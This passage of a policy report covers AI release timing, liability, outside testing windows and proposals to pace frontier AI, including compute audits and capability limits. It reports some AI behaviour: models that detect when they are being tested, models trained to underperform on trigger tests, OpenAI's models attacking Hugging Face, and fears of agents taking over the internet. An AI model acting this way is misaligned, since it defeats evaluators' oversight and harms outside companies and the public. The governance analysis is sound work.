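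Defenders can be liable too. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, models a bank and an attacker that both use AI to look for flaws in the bank's software. Early access gives the bank time to repair flaws, and liability gives it a reason to use that time. But an attacker who expects quick repairs will hurry too, so the bank's extra spending on defence can exceed the harm it prevents. Gans finds that liability should be at least as heavy with a longer head start as with a shorter one. If wider access to the model is very valuable, a shorter head start with lighter liability may be better, and sometimes the lab should release to everyone immediately.

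*Beware delaying public deployment* warns that liability could delay public releases without slowing internal use, because internal use does no direct harm to outsiders. The Hugging Face incident shows that a model can harm another company before release. But a lab probably still faces far fewer claims over a model that only its own staff use.

### Oversight that begins inside the lab

Rules that apply only to public release can widen the gap between internal and public models, since a lab can keep using and improving a model while it waits. Suppose a rule adds four weeks of testing to every public release. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 129 days, as METR estimated in October 2026, the rule makes the gap about 16% larger. If a takeoff cut the doubling time to 26 days, the same four weeks would slightly more than double the gap.

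A regulator could avoid this by requiring checks before internal use. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues for a similar change: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He expects a capable model with bad goals to do damage during training or internal tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, agrees that earlier testing would help, but warns that it is hard to securely contain a system much smarter than its builders.

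A second advantage of continuous oversight is that its cost does not rise with each release, so it does not reward labs for saving up improvements. It also spreads testers' work over the year. However, it is hard to decide when to test a model that changes every week. If a check is due whenever a model passes a certain level of capability, a lab may stop just below that level. A check every three months is harder to avoid but could miss a rapid change.

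### The rules in force in December 2026

Most current rules require labs to assess and disclose risks. None of the standing rules in the EU, California or New York sets a fixed waiting period for each model or requires government approval before release.

| Rule | Stage at which it applies | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Development, release in the EU and major updates | Labs must assess and reduce risks; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
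| California's SB 53 | Public release, with regular reports on internal use | Labs must publish a report by the release date |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Public release | Labs must publish a similar report |
| US export controls, as used on Fable | After public release | The government can cut off foreign users and staff |
| US request over GPT-5.6 | Before public release | OpenAI agreed to a limited preview |

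The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply by default to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A lab must notify the European Commission when it knows it is developing such a model. Most of the companies concerned have signed the Code of Practice to show that they comply, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

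The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model for its own tests, and order a lab to reduce risks or withdraw the model. Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if those aren't enough. Labs therefore don't have to wait for permission to launch, but they face some risk that the Commission will act afterward.

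The Code also limits how much paperwork can delay a release. A lab has to send the Commission its safety report by the launch date, but if the Commission thinks the lab is acting in good faith, the lab can send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 business days later. The report must include the lab's plans for developing the model over the next six months, which gives the regulator some warning. For its most capable public models, the lab must update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or the lab will release a better one within a month. This could encourage a slow-moving lab to launch a new model near the deadline, but OpenAI and Anthropic already release models much more often than every six months.

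SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, including how far outside evaluators were involved, before or when it releases a new or substantially changed model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. SB 53 is therefore one of the few rules with a timetable that doesn't depend on public release. Qi points out that the law requires disclosure but sets no minimum level of safety.

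The RAISE Act has similar requirements for public release and takes effect at the start of 2027. It gives labs 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

The federal government's actions in June 2026 could directly stop or delay access to models, but labs had no published timetable or standard for predicting them. Of the current approaches, this one is the most likely to create uncertainty that several labs share. Labs can prepare for a known test, but a lab that fears a sudden order might hold its model back or release it before the order comes.

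### Have rules delayed releases?

The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the AI governance research centre GovAI that covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the US. Meta did so most often, with about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

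GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a lack of computing power or of support for local languages. Data protection was the main regulatory obstacle, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or video seem to have faced more difficulty than text-only models.

These delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model. In the UK, the model with the highest score on Epoch AI's index was always available as soon as it was in the US. The only exception in the EU was the app version of Claude 3 Opus, which arrived 71 days after its US release. European developers could still use the model through its API from the start.

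Delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. One possible reason is that regulators clarified how data protection law applies to language models. This would fit the option account, since companies have less reason to wait once a legal question is settled. But the companies also became more commercial and hired more compliance staff over the same period. GovAI does not report whether delayed models arrived in Europe in bursts.

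The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed releases. It covers only ten months in which the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, and the Commission could not yet enforce them during that time. Labs also do not seem to have rushed to release models before the duties began. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched models on 5 August 2025, three days after the start date, and GPT-5 followed on 7 August.

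GovAI's method also misses delays that apply worldwide. If a European test led a lab to postpone its launch everywhere, the model would reach the EU and the US on the same day, and the study would count no delay. Its figures may therefore understate the full effect of European rules on timing.

### How long outside testers get

Under the Code, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most tests of serious risks. Labs have often given outside testers much less time. The table uses figures from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled the list from public documents, and miclchen checked only some of the entries. The list leaves out models whose developers disclosed no testing time.

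| Model | Public release | Time for outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days (METR) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 weeks (METR) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Less than a week (Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 weeks (METR) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 days (AI Security Institute) |
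| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 working days (AI Security Institute) |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days (SecureBio) |

GPT-5 comes closest to the Code's figure, with METR getting access four weeks before the release. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long. The list shows no steady decline in testing time, but in July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks.

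More testing time would not solve every problem. Testers often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit. Good tests are also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Some models can now detect when they are being tested, so a longer test may still give a misleading result. Chan says testers also have to stay on good terms with the labs, because the labs give access voluntarily.

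Crowded periods make the shortage worse. Suppose three teams can each test one model in four weeks, and labs want to release nine models in the same fortnight, as they did in April 2026. If every model needs a full test, the models will come out in three groups of three, the last of them 12 weeks after testing begins. If the labs keep their launch dates and the teams have only four weeks for all nine models, each model gets six or seven working days of testing.

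Voluntary testing works more like the second case, because a lab doesn't have to wait for the testers. Shorter tests also give a lab less reason to wait if they catch fewer flaws.

There is little public evidence that crowding has shortened particular tests. In November 2025, METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max overlapped with the AI Security Institute's work on Claude Opus 4.5, but the two organisations had different staff. Government agencies also provide some testing capacity. AI Central reports that the US testing agency had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

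Under the Code, a lab can release a model on schedule without outside testers if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A regulator that wanted to prevent releases without outside testing could give labs separate testing slots, much as Buhai suggests staggering their quiet periods. That would spread out both the testing and the releases, but a lab with a late slot would lose sales to rivals with earlier ones.

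## Proposals to pace the frontier and keep the ability to pause

Governments hold real options too. A legislature can pass an AI law now or wait until it knows more, and a bad law, like a bad release, may be hard to reverse. In 2026, AI companies and their staff also began asking for the ability to slow every leading developer at once, an option that no lab can create alone.

### Should legislators wait?

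Rinehart (2025), in the American Enterprise Institute essay *The Value of Waiting*, applies real options to AI bills. Rinehart answers the common complaint that technology is outrunning the law by arguing that regulators can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they see where problems arise, and that this flexibility has value. Rinehart doesn't say outright that statutes are hard to repeal, but the argument needs a premise like that, because legislators would lose little by passing a bad law if they could undo it overnight.

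Bernanke's rule for investors, which compares the expected loss from delay with the expected loss from a mistake, also applies to legislators. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance that a bill drafted today would target the wrong risks. A mistargeted law would prevent nothing and do 50 units of harm before they replaced it, so the expected loss from a mistake is 20. A year's experience would show them how to write the law properly. During that year, there is a probability q of an accident that does 1,000 units of lasting damage, which a well-aimed law would prevent. Today's bill has a 60% chance of being well aimed, so the expected loss from delay is 0.6 × q × 1,000, or 600q. Legislators should therefore wait only if q is below about 3.3%.

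The answer depends on how reversible each mistake is. If legislators could limit the damage from a bad law to 10, for instance by giving it an early expiry date, they should wait only if q is below about 0.7%. If the accident would do damage of only 100, they should wait unless q is above 33%. If they would learn nothing about how to write the law in another year, they have no reason to wait.

Rinehart's side has to assume that a year without a new statute is fairly safe. Rinehart points to more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, along with consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. But many of these powers apply after something has gone wrong. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, argues that after-the-fact checks don't work when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable. Rinehart thinks detection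 matters more than prevention for existential risks, which is right only if detection comes early enough to act on.

Anthropic once favoured waiting too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so early legislation would probably have missed the worst ones. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53. Like the seismic survey in the oil example, these laws are a small step that provides information before a larger commitment. By June 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview showed what AI could do in cybersecurity, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He and Rinehart disagree more about whether there is now enough information to act than about the logic of waiting for it.

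Amodei also worries that Congress can take several years to act. This delay is a reason to start drafting a bill early, because legislators can keep learning while they work on it and can still drop it.

Rinehart notes that a regulator's option to wait also creates legal uncertainty for companies. Labs share this uncertainty, so resolving it can set off a burst of releases.

### An option that no lab has alone

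On 28 July 2026, AI workers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives. The full text, which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, warns that once AI automates AI research, progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control AI. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build the necessary technical and governance tools, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

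In the earlier example from Tan's model of a race, a lab deploys AGI once its value reaches 1.25 times the cost. If an enforceable agreement made the lab certain that its rival would hold back, it would wait until the value reached 3.75 times the cost. The lab could also wait without an agreement, but its rival might then deploy first.

People who disagree about the danger can still agree to build the tools. Someone who sees only a 10% chance that a slowdown will be necessary should support them if the harm from being unable to slow down would be more than ten times the cost of the tools. This probably helped the statement attract 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, but only roughly 10% of Anthropic's employees and 3% of OpenAI's signed, according to LinkedIn-based figures that thezvi quotes.

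Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI takeover, thought the wording was too soft. He said "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of human control, and he doubted that security measures or oversight would help once AI was rapidly improving itself. If he is right, delay has little option value unless people use the time to find a better method.

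### What the proposals would limit

Rules on public release alone can widen the internal-public gap, whereas limits on training or internal use can stop it from building up.

Amodei's June proposal is mainly about release. A qualified third party would have to test models above a threshold of computing power for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. The tests would cover automated research, the ability that matters most inside a lab, but a lab could still use a failed model internally unless another rule prevented this.

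Three months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower progress in capability itself. One reason was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet.

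The essay also explains why Amodei had not supported a pause in 2023, when the question was "what would you do with the extra time?" Models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or dangerous autonomy. Researchers can now study those behaviours directly, so Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In real-options terms, both the danger and the amount that labs can learn by waiting have grown.

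The plan has three steps. First, labs would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, including to training processes. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The first step sets no limits, but nobody could verify the limits in the other two without it.

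*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which happens inside the lab, so the speed limits would have to cover training or internal use. Amodei still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

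OpenAI's proposal concerns training most directly. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) tracking progress by how well models predict text. Pachocki asks developers not to cross "common limits" until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone, after which they could continue to the next limit (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Pachocki did not name a starting level or a date, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting.

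Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) dismissed its principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair complaint about a limit with no number, although Pachocki's version describes how a number would work.

The AI Futures Project proposes letting labs use a model internally for AI research only after a minimum delay, such as nine months, from the end of its training. The public might then get a model before its developer could use it for research, which would reverse the usual order. The rule would also remove one reason to hold models back, because a lab would gain no research advantage from keeping a new model to itself.

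| Proposal | What it would limit | Likely effect on the internal-public gap |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's testing law (June) | Public release | Could widen it while a release is blocked |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | Nothing until governments use the tools | None yet |
| Nine-month rule (August) | Internal use for AI research | Could put public models ahead of those used for research |
| Amodei's three steps (September) | The rate of progress, once the second step begins | Could stop it growing, if the limits cover training or internal use |
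| Amodei's five principles (November) | Release through testing; training or internal use through speed limits | Depends on which parts become law |
| OpenAI's common limits (November) | Training | Lets public models catch up while labs wait at a limit |

Charts that Anthropic published on 4 December include unreleased internal models from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

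### Why the pace is hard to measure

A limit needs a measure that every lab can apply and none can easily avoid. Computing power is a candidate because regulators can count chips, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, reports that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capability in recent years. Kaplan and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) both report that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training.

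If regulators count computing power the way Anthropic does, most of the company's 2026 models fall below the threshold in California's SB 53. A testing law like the one Amodei proposed in June would not cover them either if it used the same threshold.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give a sense of how quickly a fixed cap on computing power would weaken. They trained small models using methods and datasets published between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, after two years under a fixed cap, a lab could train models that would have needed 3.5 times the computing power at the start. The experiment covered only pretraining, at a scale far below that of frontier models, so the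 rate for leading labs could be quite different.

Pachocki's measure, perplexity, would capture these gains. It shows how uncertain a language model is about the next token, or word fragment, in a text. Its logarithm is:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

N is the number of tokens in a test passage, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score is better. With a log-perplexity of 0.69, a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

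Different labs' scores aren't directly comparable. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the terms in the brackets add up to −690 for both. If one lab's system divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's divides it into 1,300, the first model scores 0.69 and the second scores 0.53, which makes the second look far more advanced. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Labs could fix this by dividing by the number of characters and using the same test passages, but they would have to agree on the passages and keep them out of the training data.

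Perplexity also does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as Kaplan's main reason for thinking that OpenAI's limit would not work. OpenAI's own figures support the objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they were released nearly three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the progress that came from reasoning models.

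Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would remain under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose about half as fast as the best open-weight score, with a 95% confidence range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading labs, a cap would reduce their recent pace of 14 ECI points a year to about 7. The slowdown would probably be smaller in practice, because labs would move researchers and chips to training that the cap didn't cover.

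Regulators could measure capability directly, but labs might train models to do badly on the tests that trigger a limit. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Regulators may need several measures at once, since a lab that avoids one limit would often still reach another.

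### Enforcement and the interests of the leading firm

Another approach limits how labs divide their computing power. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring them to use at least 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which would leave at most 5% for improving capability. The publication requirement would discourage labs from disguising capability research as safety work, because they would have to share the results with their rivals.

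*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how an auditor could check such a limit. The lab logs every job its chips run, including who started it and which data it used. It classifies each job as capability work or something else, then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them. In one example, a lab reduces capability research from 66% of its computing power to 20%.

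Dean and Larsen say that this basic method has too many loopholes, such as moving work to another company's chips, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a lab reporting 20% might be using 26%, which would still be a large reduction. Deciding what counts as capability work is harder. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to count doubtful cases as capability work. The simplest rule would count everything a lab does, but would leave no allowance for safety research or serving customers.

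Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should design these rules at all. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and Karpf argues that each of the proposals benefits the company. A leader does lose less by waiting when a limit binds everyone, because rivals can't catch up in the meantime. But that protection would also make a sincere leader willing to slow down. The company's interest is therefore a reason to let someone else set the terms, but it doesn't show that the policy is wrong.

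Karpf criticizes embedded evaluators by contrasting them with bank supervisors, who have power because the law requires banks to admit them. The evaluators work at a lab by invitation, for a fraction of what its staff earn, and may hope to be hired there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early test, gives the criticism some support. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic may be right, and METR could at least disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence they covered. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. A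 government auditor with legal powers could keep the same secrets without depending on the lab's permission.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs regularly publish figures on how much of their AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs use their computing power.

### Rivals abroad

A country that slows its own labs may lose its lead. Suppose American labs are four months ahead of a Chinese rival and then halve their pace. If the rival continues at full speed, it catches up in eight months.

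The AI Futures Project replies that American limits would also slow Chinese labs, because the American models they copy would be less advanced and there would be fewer new methods to steal. If this reduced the rival's pace by a quarter, the rival would need 16 months to catch up. The size of this effect is uncertain, and it would shrink as Chinese labs came to rely more on their own research. The group suggests adjusting the American limit as evidence arrives, tightening it if China adopts similar rules and relaxing it if China speeds up.

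Amodei would pursue talks with China while keeping export controls on chips, which help preserve the lead that a slowdown would use up. By November, the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. An agreement on the pace of AI development would need far more verification than a hotline, and 凤凰网 notes that President Trump has opposed broad limits on development.

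### When a limit ends

A common limit could cause a burst of releases, which separate decisions to wait rarely do. Labs that would have reached a capability level months apart would all stop just below it. If one lab then found a way to monitor more advanced models and shared it, every lab that adopted the method could resume at the same time. Unused computing power, as discussed earlier, could make the jump larger.

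Labs might also prepare for the end of a pause. The AI Futures Project warns that they could generate training data and save it for later. Even if they used all their computing power to serve customers, their engineers could keep making models cheaper to run.

Lifting the limit gradually would reduce the jump. In Dean and Larsen's example, a lab that went straight from 20% back to 66% would more than triple its capability research. If the limit rose in four equal proportional steps, to 27%, 36%, 49% and 66%, each step would increase that research by about a third. Auditors could check for stored data or unexpected gains before allowing the next step. Pachocki's series of limits would work in a similar way if each step were small.

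The limit set by the nine-month rule rises automatically as more models become old enough. Ending the rule suddenly would still cause a jump, because at METR's 129-day doubling time, the newest models can handle tasks about 4.4 times as long as those from nine months earlier. Shortening the delay by one month at a time would increase task length by about 18% at each step.

However, a gradual return to full speed may relax the limits at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project wants the greatest slowdown late in a takeoff, when mistakes are most dangerous and AI can contribute most to safety research. It would eventually replace fixed limits with a cap on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Labs could then speed up only by showing that doing so was safe, whatever the date. The group accepts that 1% is far higher than aviation standards allow, and that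 the rule would depend on assessors' judgement and could be abused for political ends.
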